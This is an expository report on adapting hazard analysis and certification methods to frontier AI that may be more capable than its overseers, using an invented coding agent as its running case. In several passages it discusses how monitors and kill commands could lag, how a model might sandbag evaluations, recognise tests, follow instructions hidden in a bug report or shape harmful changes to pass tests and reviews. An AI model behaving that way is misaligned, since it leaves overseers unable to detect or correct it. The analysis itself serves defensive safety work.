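# Hazard logs, barrier analysis and certification for AI systems more capable than their operators

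## Safety management and the operator who knows less than the system

Safety management means finding out how a machine, plant or organisation could hurt people and reducing that danger to a level people will accept. Airlines, nuclear operators, railways and chemical plants follow much the same routine. Engineers identify hazards, record them, add barriers against them, test the barriers and argue that the remaining danger is acceptable. An independent body then decides whether it agrees. Researchers have proposed the same routine for frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI models. But the routine developed around systems that their engineers understood, or could understand with enough effort, whereas some AI models now outperform the people who analyse, supervise and certify them, at least at some tasks.

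A petrol tank at a fuel depot illustrates the basic vocabulary. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for the committees that write safety standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, which here is the petrol. A hazardous event is one in which the hazard can cause harm, such as the tank overfilling and vapour drifting across the yard. Risk is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. The guide splits the probability into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. An overflow on an empty site therefore carries less risk to people than the same overflow during a shift change.

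A barrier is a technical, human or organisational measure that prevents a hazardous event or limits its consequences. The depot's barriers are a sensor that shuts the inlet valve when the tank is full, an operator who watches the level, a rule against filling two tanks at once, and a wall that holds spilled petrol. All of them can fail. The risk that remains with every control in place is the residual risk, and a named person has to accept it or reduce it further. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the example of a nuclear plant, which always carries some risk of a radiological spill because it runs on radioactive material. Under British regulation, the owner has to make such risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and may stop once the cost of reducing them further is grossly out of proportion to the gain.

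ISO/IEC define "safe" as protected from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, whereas most people take it to mean protected from all hazards. The definition therefore excludes hazards that nobody has thought of, which matters a good deal for AI.

### The routine, step by step

Sources divide the steps of safety management differently. The US Department of Defense's page *System Safety* lists eight elements. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) also lists eight, but divides them differently and uses an aircraft autopilot as its example. Bloomfield and Rushby have both spent decades working on the assurance of critical software.

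The engineers first describe the autopilot's environment: the airframe, the weather, the crew, the sensors and how often each sensor fails. They write down what the autopilot should do there, such as hold an altitude within some range. Then they *identify* hazards, such as the nose pitching down without a command, by asking how the environment and the intended behavior could together lead to harm. Formal methods for this include Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which goes through a system part by part, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback. The engineers *record* each hazard in a hazard log, with its causes, controls, owner, evidence and status.

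Next they *control* the hazards, in a fixed order of preference. ISO/IEC put inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last, because a property of the design tends to last, while guards fail or people bypass them, and users ignore instructions. Under the resulting safety requirements for a civil aircraft, no single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, and such a failure must be so unlikely that engineers don't expect one in the entire lifetime of all aircraft of the type. Controls also introduce new hazards. If the engineers add a fire suppression system to the electronics bay, they have to ask what happens when that system fails. They repeat the analysis until it leads to no further changes.

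Then they *test* the measures. AcqNotes' *System Safety* says that the American military standard MIL-STD-882E, on which the Department of Defense bases its eight elements, separates two checks, whether someone has put the measure in place and whether it works. Next they *argue*, in a safety case, that the evidence shows the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An independent body may then *certify* the system, formally finding that it meets stated requirements. In the military version, the proper authority must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it, and the government records the exact configuration that the authority accepted. Finally, the operator keeps *monitoring* the system until it is scrapped, adding new hazards to the log.

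This routine has a very good record in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby know of no accident to a modern aircraft caused by a failure of verification, the step where engineers check that the product meets its safety requirements. The accidents trace to requirements that did not cover all the hazards. The example they give is the pair of fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down. The engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. The routine is therefore weaker at identifying hazards than at checking a product against its requirements, and identifying hazards is the part that depends most on understanding the system.

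### What the routine takes for granted

Safety management assumes that someone knows what the system is meant to do and how it does it. Engineers design an autopilot to a specification, but developers train a language model on a simple objective, typically predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats this discovery of capabilities after training as the main break with older practice.

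The routine also assumes that the running system is the one that was approved. Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update its model without notifying the companies that build on it. The approval then applies to a version that is no longer in use.

Estimating probabilities requires historical data. Aviation has decades of flights and extensive data on component failures. No comparable record exists for the catastrophic risks that worry AI researchers, because these events have never happened.

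An AI system may also fail intentionally, for example by misbehaving because no inspector is present, which a valve cannot do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) says that traditional hazard analysis has worked best where failures trace to broken components, in systems that do not learn, adapt or gain new capabilities. Engineers do plan for malice, but they have mostly treated it as a separate subject. Bloomfield and Rushby use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its environment and "security" for the harm the environment may do to the system. An AI model that works against its own operators does not fit neatly into either category, because the adversary would be the system itself.

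The last assumption is that the analysts can predict the system better than the system can predict them. This is obviously true of a petrol tank, so nobody writes it down. But a frontier model has been trained on a great deal of human writing, including writing about how people test AI models, and it may recognise a test when it meets one. The analysts' own understanding of the system is also less certain than it was. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this evidence is no longer reliable, because AI tools can now produce coherent documents that no human understands, and companies are in a hurry. The paper proposes that whoever approves a system should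 have to show that they can explain it, predict its behaviour and challenge the case for it. It includes tests for this, but they have not yet been tried on anyone.

None of these assumptions holds perfectly in older industries either. The 737 engineers misjudged their own system, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already handle human operators, partial information and gradual drift. Frontier AI is new in that all five assumptions can fail at once.

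### "More capable than its operators"

The capability gap is how far an AI system exceeds its operators at the task they are supposed to supervise. The term covers several situations, which do not all cause the same problems.

Railway signalling equipment reacts faster than any signaller, but this is a manageable problem because engineers can check its logic beforehand. A system that knows more than its supervisor is harder to manage, because it may use a technique the supervisor has never met, though a supervisor with time can look it up. A system skilled at finding weaknesses is harder still, because it may find a hole in a barrier that the barrier's designers missed. The most serious case is a system whose good results the supervisor could not tell from its bad ones even with unlimited time, because testing, safety arguments and certification all depend on people being able to check things.

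The clearest recent measurement of this knowledge gap concerns security weaknesses. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started with a machine on the network but no login for any of its Windows domains. They had to recover the scrambled password of the research domain's chief administrator, and AISI had not deliberately left a way to reach it. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives just over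 five hours, presumably for a single fast run.) AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test, and a model solved it the first time it was used.

The result has substantial caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections, and no human defenders were watching. A router configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services more easily than the designers had intended. The mistake weakens the result as a measure of how well the models could attack a well-run company, but strengthens it as an illustration of the capability gap. AISI built the network with a specialist security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture, yet the mistake was still there for the models to use.

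The evidence on checking is weaker. Kerner's *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Only 26 per cent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47 per cent said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review paid for the survey, and engineers who lack confidence may still be able to check the code. TechRadar's *Les agents IA écrivent beaucoup plus de code* summarises a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton in which the average code review lengthened from 7.03 to 10.48 days with the use of AI. The difficulty here is volume, because AI produces more code than people have time to read.

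The gap also varies widely between tasks. Chen and Stratton found about 30 per cent more code but no statistically significant rise in finished software, and they suggest that AI-written code needs noticeably more correction. The National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. A company may be much worse than its coding agent at spotting exploitable flaws and still catch the agent's ordinary bugs every day.

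### A coding agent with permission to merge

Suppose a software company runs an AI coding agent built on a frontier model. The agent may read the company's whole code base, its internal documentation and its list of open bugs. It may write code and tests and merge changes into the main branch, the version that is released to customers automatically every night. It may run programs only inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that can reach a short list of outside servers. It has no passwords for the live service and no authority to change its own permissions.

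A second copy of the same model reviews every change. A human engineer must also approve any change to logins, payments, the release system or the monitoring. A smaller, older model reads the log of the agent's commands and flags anything odd to an engineer on call, who can suspend the agent. The head of engineering owns the residual risk.

In the terms used for the fuel depot, the hazard is an agent that can alter software people depend on. The hazardous event is the merge of a harmful change, whether the agent made a mistake, followed an instruction that an outsider had hidden in a bug report, or pursued some aim of its own. The barriers are the sandbox, the tests, the two reviews, the monitor and the ability to restore yesterday's version. The company is invented, but the arrangement is not unusual. Barrett and colleagues tried their own method on a similar case, a fictional robotics firm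 that wants a coding agent to write the software for robots that work beside people.

### How the methods reached AI

Researchers were treating advanced AI as a safety-critical system before today's models existed. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum applied fault trees and event trees, two standard diagrams of causes and consequences, to the scenario of a superintelligent AI taking over. Others tried single techniques over the next few years. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) was the first broad review. It is addressed to firms such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that aim to build AI as good as people at most cognitive work.

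Koessler and Schuett began with the techniques listed in an international standard, IEC 31010, and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, for a total of more than a hundred. They dropped those that deal only with business risk or neglect rare disasters, and favoured those that handle complex interactions and combine the views of many people. They kept ten, including STPA, the bow-tie diagram and the risk matrix, a grid that ranks risks by likelihood and consequence. They wrote that risk managers in other fields would find these techniques obvious. They also wrote that the techniques would not suffice for catastrophic risks from AI, and that companies also needed to test their models directly for dangerous capabilities.

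Later authors took up individual methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposed STPA, one of the ten, as the groundwork for safety cases. By 2026 Feakins and colleagues were complaining that AI researchers had borrowed the safety case without the risk management throughout a system's life that makes it valuable.

In 2023, Koessler and Schuett left out the techniques that keep people reliable at routine tasks, because they could see no routine task at an AI company that might lead to catastrophe if an employee did it badly. They added that this should change if companies ever gave employees the job of overseeing a dangerous AI system. An engineer who spends the day approving a coding agent's merges now has something close to that job.

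## Hazard analysis: FMEA, HAZOP, STPA and FRAM

An engineer who looks for hazards only by asking what could go wrong cannot know when to stop. Formal methods of hazard analysis break that question into many smaller ones, and analysts must answer each. Depending on the method, they go through the parts of the system, the steps of a process, the commands that people and machines give one another, or the ways everyday work varies.

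### FMEA: scoring failures one at a time

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes the standard steps of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) as hospitals use them. A team drawn from several professions maps a process and lists the ways each step could fail, with the causes and effects. The team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how much harm it could do), occurrence (how often it is likely to happen) and detection (how hard it would be to notice, with 10 meaning that nobody would). Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number, and the team addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

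Here are two rows that the software company's engineers might write about their coding agent, with invented scores:

| Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A change drops the check that a customer owns the support ticket they are opening | Customers can read one another's messages | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| A change leaks memory | The site slows down over several days | 3 | 8 | 4 | 96 |

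On these numbers, the engineers deal with the slow site first. They gave the missing check a 3 for detection because the tests and the second copy of the model have caught most accidental mistakes of that sort. But if the agent drops the check because an outsider hid an instruction in a bug report, it can shape the change to pass the tests, since it can read them and writes many of them. The detection score should then be 10, which raises the risk priority number from 84 to 280 for the same flaw.

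The engineers cannot tell which detection score is right, because that depends on what the agent is trying to do and how well it can hide it. The score for a corroding valve depends on the valve and the inspection, and the valve does not adapt to the inspection. A capable agent might adapt, and a record of past catches is poor evidence about failures that a person or an agent wanted to conceal.

Multiplying the scores is dubious even when nothing is hidden. Shebl and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bowles, point out that the scores only rank failures. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so its product with two other scores has no clear meaning. With severity listed first, scores of 3, 8 and 8 and scores of 8, 3 and 8 both give 192, but raising severity by one point increases the first product to 256 and the second to only 216.

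This affected the rankings in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, which covers lung radiotherapy at a British centre. The highest number went to giving patients breathing coaching they did not need (5 × 8 × 10 = 400). Staff overriding a failed radiation dose check scored lower (9 × 4 × 10 = 360), although the team thought it could do much more harm. When the study ranked the failures by severity first, the order of these two was reversed.

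### HAZOP: deviations from what the designers intended

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways each part of a process could deviate from its design intent. As Koessler and Schuett describe it, a facilitator leads workshop participants through the process element by element, prompting them with guide words such as "no" and "less". The participants identify deviations and write down their causes and effects. For a pipe that should carry 40 litres a minute, "more" might lead them to consider a flow of 60 litres a minute, which overflows a tank.

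The company could run the same exercise on a task it gives the coding agent, such as making the search page faster and merging the change once the tests pass:

- **No:** the agent merges nothing but marks the task as finished.
- **More:** it also rewrites the module next door.
- **Early:** it merges before the tests have finished.
- **Other than:** it speeds up the search by dropping old records from the index.

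The guide word "early" is useful because it leads the engineers to ask what stops a merge while the tests are running, which they can answer without knowing anything about the model's abilities. "More" and "other than" are harder because they have to know what the right change would have been. Suppose the engineer asked for a faster page, and the agent made it faster by storing the results of popular searches, but the stored results still show items that customers have deleted. Whether this counts as a deviation depends on whether the engineer also intended the results to leave out deleted items, and nobody wrote that down.

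Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected HAZOP partly for this reason when they chose methods for analysing a coding agent inside an AI company. They write that HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear intent and makes no allowance for an adversary. The company should probably write tighter specifications for narrow tasks, but much of the point of a capable agent is that the engineers do not have to spell out the solution. The more they leave to the agent, the less the workshop has to compare the result with. The guide word "other than" covers everything the designers did not intend, but participants can only list the deviations they can imagine.

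Koessler and Schuett did not recommend FMEA or HAZOP. They regarded both as hardware reliability tools that might be too simple for AI catastrophes, where many events interact, though they allowed that hardware techniques might become more relevant later. Carlucci and colleagues criticized FMEA on similar grounds. They also did not choose fault trees or bow-tie diagrams, partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They considered assigning probabilities to the whole path to a catastrophe, but that would require an agreed way of dividing the path into steps and some history of such catastrophes, and neither exists.

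### STPA: the command that comes too late

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. For example, a manager controls an engineer, who controls an agent, which controls some code. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and acts on a *process model*, its beliefs about what it controls. When those beliefs are wrong or the feedback is late, even a sensible controller gives the wrong command.

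Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to a case close to that of the software company, a frontier AI developer whose own engineers use a coding agent. They built a composite developer from public documents, mainly those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and gave it a fairly full set of safeguards, including sandboxes, automated monitors, human code review and channels for reporting incidents. They wanted to know what could still go wrong with these safeguards in place.

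**Step 1: losses and hazardous states.** The analysts list the outcomes that the people responsible would find unacceptable. Carlucci and colleagues list six and concentrate on two, the theft or leak of intellectual property and the loss of human control over the company's code and infrastructure. The analysts then list the system states that could lead to those losses in bad conditions. (STPA practitioners call these states "hazards", but ISO/IEC uses the word differently.) Carlucci and colleagues list eight, including an agent with more permissions than its task needs, an agent that works too fast for its overseers to detect and stop a problem, and safeguards that do not match the model's actual capabilities.

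Inverting each state gives a constraint. The safeguards must match the model's capabilities. If they do not, the company must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. If harm has already occurred, the company must halt the model and audit everything the model did in the meantime.

In step 2, the analysts draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom and what feedback comes back. A safety and security team sits at the top and can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a more trusted model. The software engineers can also shut the agent down, give it instructions and change its permissions. The agent writes code and runs commands that act on the codebase, at the bottom, so it is both a controller and something that people control.

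**Step 3: unsafe control actions.** The analysts take each command in turn and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA has four types of answer. For the software company's on-call engineer, who can suspend the agent, they might look like this:

- The engineer does not suspend the agent while it is doing harm.
- The engineer suspends it when nothing is wrong, perhaps halfway through a change that only works when complete.
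- The engineer suspends it too late, after the harmful change has reached customers.
- The engineer lifts the suspension too soon, before anyone has found the cause.

In step 4 of STPA, analysts identify loss scenarios. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, whether from a bad decision by a controller with good information or from information that is wrong or late. They also consider correct commands that never arrive or that arrive but have no effect.

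Carlucci and colleagues single out as an example the command to "kill" an instance of the AI, given only after it has produced something dangerous. They trace the delay to two causes. The security team may recognise the problem but lose time to the company's decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team. Their appendix adds two more causes, a warning that gets lost among routine alerts and a harmful output that other automated systems have already picked up.

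According to the paper, OpenAI has reported that about 30 minutes pass between the end of an agent's session and human review. Suppose the software company has the same delay and releases its software at 2:00 every night. The agent merges a harmful change at 1:45, and the monitor flags it at once. The engineer on call sees the alert at 2:15 and suspends the agent within seconds, but customers have already had the change for 15 minutes. An FMEA team would probably have written a row for a monitor that fails to flag a harmful change, but that row doesn't cover this case, because the monitor flagged the change and no component failed.

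An experienced security engineer might have thought of the late command without STPA. The advantage of STPA is that it requires someone to ask about timing for every command, including those that seem too dull to worry about. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) similarly concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss, but does not claim that only STPA could find them. The paper compared STPA's results with a safety case sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, so the comparison does not show how many causes a determined team would have missed without STPA.

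### When the controller understands less than the controlled

STPA does not require a controller to be cleverer than the thing it controls. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* gives the example of a chief executive, who controls an organisation of thousands of people who collectively know far more than any executive could. The comparison is fair but limited. The paper notes that an AI may differ from a workforce in its speed, in how hard it pursues an objective and in how far it can scale up a deception.

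The paper provides a table of AI-specific causes for analysts to use as prompts in the last step of STPA. Some of these causes involve the capability gap. When an AI acts faster than a person can respond to feedback, the person has to rely on predictions, which may be poor if the AI is complex. A person may also underestimate the AI because it has developed new abilities or deliberately underperformed in testing, and the safeguards will then be designed for a weaker system.

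The STPA worksheet entry "the agent ignores the command" covers two cases that call for opposite responses. The AI may be pursuing aims of its own, or it may share its designers' aims, understand them better than its controller does, and refuse because obeying would cause harm. The two refusals could look the same to the controller, and the worksheet does not help the controller tell them apart at the time.

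Many of the table's rows applied in a test case, an invented intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages. The table covers only a single human-run control loop during normal operation. It leaves out systems with several AI agents, systems that improve themselves, arrangements with no single controller, and controllers made up of people and AI together. The software company already falls outside these limits, because its agent, first reviewer and monitor are all AI models.

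### STECA: commands that nobody is named to give

STPA needs a control structure, and an outsider can use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to extract one from a "concept of operations", a document that describes who will control a planned system and how. The analysts check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone holds each safety responsibility, and whether the controllers coordinate, and they record anything missing as a finding.

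AI companies do not publish such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their composite developer. They built a table of 21 control relationships from the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on particular models, and two laws, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. They marked what the sources stated, implied or left out, and deliberately did not fill the gaps with guesses. In the method's second pass, the analysts compare the resulting requirements with outside research, press investigations and whistleblowers' accounts, and judge whether each requirement is met, violated or impossible to assess.

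The table yielded about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public record is fairly detailed on sandboxes, monitors and code review, where the open questions are mostly about quantity, such as whether reviewers can keep up with the number of changes. It becomes thin on who is in charge. Four control actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

- keeping the policy on what the model may access up to date
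- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model when confidence in it drops
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, which is odd because SB 53 requires all three. The companies may well have people doing all four jobs. Carlucci and colleagues say that the gaps they found are in what the companies publish and may not be gaps in what the companies do.

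The sources also do not identify who writes the rules that the published safeguards enforce. These safeguards are a sandbox, a list of permitted commands, access controls and automatic tests of security properties. Code reviewers look at changes one at a time, so a long series of small exceptions could loosen the rules without anyone noticing their combined effect.

The paper also reports that a named officer can expand a model's use, by authorising temporary deployment before a full audit, while nobody has the matching power to reduce it. Its own table partly contradicts this, because it gives the same officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment as part of decisions about scaling. However, no named person can pause a model already in use.

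The software company would also do poorly on this test. It has named people to suspend the agent and to own the residual risk, but it has not said who decides which outside servers the sandbox can reach, who may restart a suspended agent, or who checks that the monitor still works after an upgrade. Finding such gaps takes an afternoon and doesn't require understanding the model.

### FRAM: how ordinary work wears safeguards down

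An STPA team looks for unsafe commands. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed, is for cases where every command is reasonable but the result is still bad. Analysts describe the work as a set of functions, each with an output and up to five other aspects: its input, the conditions it needs to start, the resources it uses up, the rules that control it and its timing. When one function's output feeds into another, the two are coupled, and variation in one can spread to the other. The analysts then examine what happens when several functions are at the edge of their normal, acceptable range at the same time.

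Carlucci and colleagues used six functions. Four are daily activities: a developer assigns and submits work, the agent writes code, someone decides whether to merge it, and a monitoring team reviews what the agent did. The other two, providing the infrastructure and setting the policies, are background functions. Most of the variation converged at the merge decision, because that decision depends on the developer, the agent, the policies and the monitor's risk score. But monitoring happens after a session ends, so the score may arrive after the code has been merged.

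From this model the researchers derived four ways in which safeguards could erode without anything failing.

The first is drift. Over several months, a company grants exceptions to its permissions, deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and keeps the same number of reviewers while the number of changes grows. Each decision is sensible, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin of safety, so safeguards that looked independent weaken together.

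A model upgrade can do the same damage suddenly, because the monitoring still fits the old model, while the new one may behave differently and have different abilities. The software company's monitor is already an older and smaller model than the agent, so every upgrade of the agent widens the gap unless someone upgrades the monitor too.

A slower process affects the codebase itself, as the agent reads existing code for guidance, adds to it, and later uses its own additions to guide the next task. After a year, much of what the reviewers treat as normal, including the tests, may reflect the agent's judgement. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests that should catch it may contain it too.

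In the last pattern, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation of each change before the code tends to check whether the code does what the explanation claims, which is easier than working out independently whether the code is right. The researchers think this would affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

They also discarded two patterns. They judged the first, in which data leaked out through side effects, unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The second amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

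Still, nobody has shown that any of the four is happening. FRAM practitioners normally watch people at work, because documents don't describe exactly what people do, but Carlucci and colleagues had only the documents. They also had to override FRAM's assumption that technology behaves consistently, which is false of an AI agent. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent trying to get a harmful change past the reviewers could exploit the same drift, but the method gives analysts no way to represent an agent that looks for when the safeguards are weakest.

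The researchers chose not to rank their findings by likelihood or severity, since that would need incident histories and review statistics that only the developers hold. They suggest what the developers could measure, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, the number of agent-written changes per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. Some of these figures would help an attacker, so the researchers propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence. This seems sensible, and a year of such data would make the drift pattern in particular easy to confirm or refute.

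### Would another team find the same hazards?

Carlucci and colleagues write that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which still depend on judgement but make it open to inspection. That is a fair defence, but a company that relies on a list of hazards needs some idea of how much the list leaves out. The best evidence on this comes from hospitals, where researchers can compare analysts' lists with what went wrong.

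In 2009, Shebl and colleagues had teams at two English teaching hospitals carry out FMEAs on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then went through three years of incident reports from the same hospital trust and found 22 within the scope of the analyses. The teams had foreseen the type of failure in 13 of them. Of the nine they had missed, two involved prescribing the drug by the wrong route and seven involved a dose that the patient never received.

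An omitted dose is one of the simplest medication errors. It was also the most common error in the reports, which covered the period up to January 2009, so it had already happened repeatedly in the hospitals where the team members worked. The sample is small, and staff do not report every error. But if experienced professionals can overlook such a familiar failure in a process they carry out every week, it is hard to be confident that a list of the ways a new AI model could cause harm is complete.

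Their scores did not match the record well either. The teams expected most failures to happen at least once a month, but staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Under-reporting may explain part of the difference. The researchers concluded that teams need sources of information beyond their own experience, and that hospitals should not set priorities by FMEA alone.

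People also score the same failure differently. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* reports that, at the British radiotherapy centre, individual scores for 17 of 34 failure modes varied by more than five points on at least one of the ten-point scales. The team settled the differences in a meeting, where it also removed two failure modes and added four. *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)* reports that rankings for a radiation treatment used at two institutions varied between professions and between institutions. Some of this variation was legitimate, because the institutions worked differently. An AI developer and an outside auditor might disagree for the same reason, and each could be right about the system it knows.

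Many proposed analyses are never completed. During the six-month trial in *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff at a children's hospital proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. Seven of the other 11 failed because the participants had no time. A software company that replaces its agent's model several times a year would have to repeat its analysis each time, with engineers who are already behind on code review.

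Language models could save that time. Carlucci and colleagues used one to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and then used a separate instance to group them into about 30 general types. They warn that a model can skew which scenarios people consider, and treat the results as candidates for further study.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that takes a language model through the whole of STPA. For every command in the control structure, the tool creates an empty slot for each of the four types of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot omit one by oversight. The paper also lists ways language models fail at this work without such guardrails, including citing safety standards that do not exist and writing requirements too vague to test, such as that the system should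 be safe.

The researchers then applied the tool to its own design and looked in its output for 29 principles that they thought such a tool should follow. Two Claude models working together, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4, covered 26 of the principles, while a weaker pair covered 15. This suggests that the quality of the analysis depends a good deal on the analyst's capability. But the researchers scored the output by matching words, which cannot show whether the reasoning was sound, and the models' instructions included the principles. The models were probably not just copying, because in a later experiment models with no such instructions raised even more of the hazards specific to AI tools. The researchers also report that an earlier jump to 100 per cent coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed settings.

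The study's most useful finding about repeatability is that measured agreement depends heavily on how entries are matched. The tool originally compared two models' analyses by matching identifiers, so it reported total disagreement when the models had only given the same controller different names. The researchers then switched to comparing the words in each entry. Comparing meanings instead raised the match rates for losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints by 43 to 61 percentage points. A statement that two analyses agree 40 per cent of the time therefore means little without a definition of what counts as the same hazard, whether the analyses come from models or from teams of people.

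If stronger models are better at hazard analysis, the company will be tempted to use its strongest model, which may well be the one running the coding agent. That model would then determine which of its own hazards the engineers hear about. Carlucci and colleagues include this among their eight hazardous states, as a case where the system under evaluation has influenced the safety criteria. A model from another developer would be less closely tied to the agent, though it might miss some of the same hazards.

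### Hazards that nobody can foresee

FMEA and HAZOP need someone to name the failure. An FMEA team cannot add a row for a technique it has never heard of, and a HAZOP workshop can only record it under the guide word "other than". STPA and FRAM depend less on foresight about the AI, because analysts can learn much of what they need by studying the people and equipment around it. A suspension that comes 15 minutes too late fails to prevent the harm, whether the agent has leaked data, broken the payments page or done something nobody has thought of. Engineers can measure how long an alert takes to reach a person and how quickly a merged change reaches customers without knowing what the change will be.

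This also leads to safeguards against unforeseen hazards. Carlucci and colleagues include a constraint that when an agent outpaces its overseers, the company must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. The software company could do this by holding each night's release until someone has dealt with every alert. It would lose some speed but be safer against any harmful change that the monitor flags, including kinds that don't appear in any analysis.

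An STPA control diagram contains only the connections that the analysts know about. The designers of the Zero Energy network had missed the mistake in its router. An STPA team working from their design would have left the route that the mistake opened out of the diagram, and so analysed the wrong network. These omissions matter more when a system is more skilled at finding such routes. STPA has no step that reveals them, so someone has to attack the real network to find them.

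The constraint that safeguards must match the model's capabilities has a similar weakness. It is surely correct, and a company could adopt it immediately. But to apply it, the company has to know what the model can do, which the analysts were already unsure of. They can require someone to measure the model's capabilities, but the measurement has to come from testing, and if the model underperformed in tests, inadequate safeguards would look sufficient.

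*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* leaves open whether the approach can be applied to AI far more capable than people, and notes that no hazard analysis technique can guarantee a complete list of hazards. If such an AI could not be controlled at all, no correct control structure for it would exist. The paper suggests that trying to draw one might still be worthwhile, because it could show the designers that they should not build the system. That would depend on the analysts recognising that their diagram was inadequate, which could be hard because a diagram can include every expected controller, command and feedback arrow and still describe controls that would fail.

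## The hazard log

Hazard analysis produces a list of hazards, and a hazard log keeps track of each one from the day someone identifies it until the system goes out of service. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log* (2022) sets out the procedure for keeping one for British military equipment. It notes that some people find the name misleading, because the log also covers accidents, controls and the reasons for accepting each risk.

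### From open to closed

The Ministry of Defence suggests dividing the log into five parts. An introduction identifies the system, its intended use and the scales for rating risk. One part lists possible accidents, and another lists the hazards that could lead to them. A short statement gives the system's overall risk class, and a journal records each entry and the reports and meetings it was based on.

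Cassandra, the Ministry of Defence's hazard log software, stores hazards, causes, controls and accidents as separate records, which users can link. The ministry's *Cassandra/eCassandra Help Guide* (2016) demonstrates this with a glider. The links are useful when a control fails. For example, an engineer who finds a hole in a coding agent's sandbox could look up every hazard the sandbox was supposed to control.

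A new entry in the hazard log starts with the status "open". The engineers then work out how the hazard could lead to an accident, rate the risk, choose controls and give each control an owner, such as the contractor for a design change or the users for an operating procedure. The controls usually belong to different people, so the only single owner of the hazard itself is the senior person responsible for the whole system.

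An entry in the hazard log stays open until someone confirms that every control is in place. If one control is an operating procedure that won't be written until next year, the entry stays open until then. Closing an entry means that the agreed work is done and someone has accepted the remaining risk, so the hazard may well still exist. Nobody may delete an entry. If a hazard turns out not to matter, the log's administrator marks it "out of scope" or "not considered credible" and records why. Engineers revisit an entry when there is an incident, a design change or new information.

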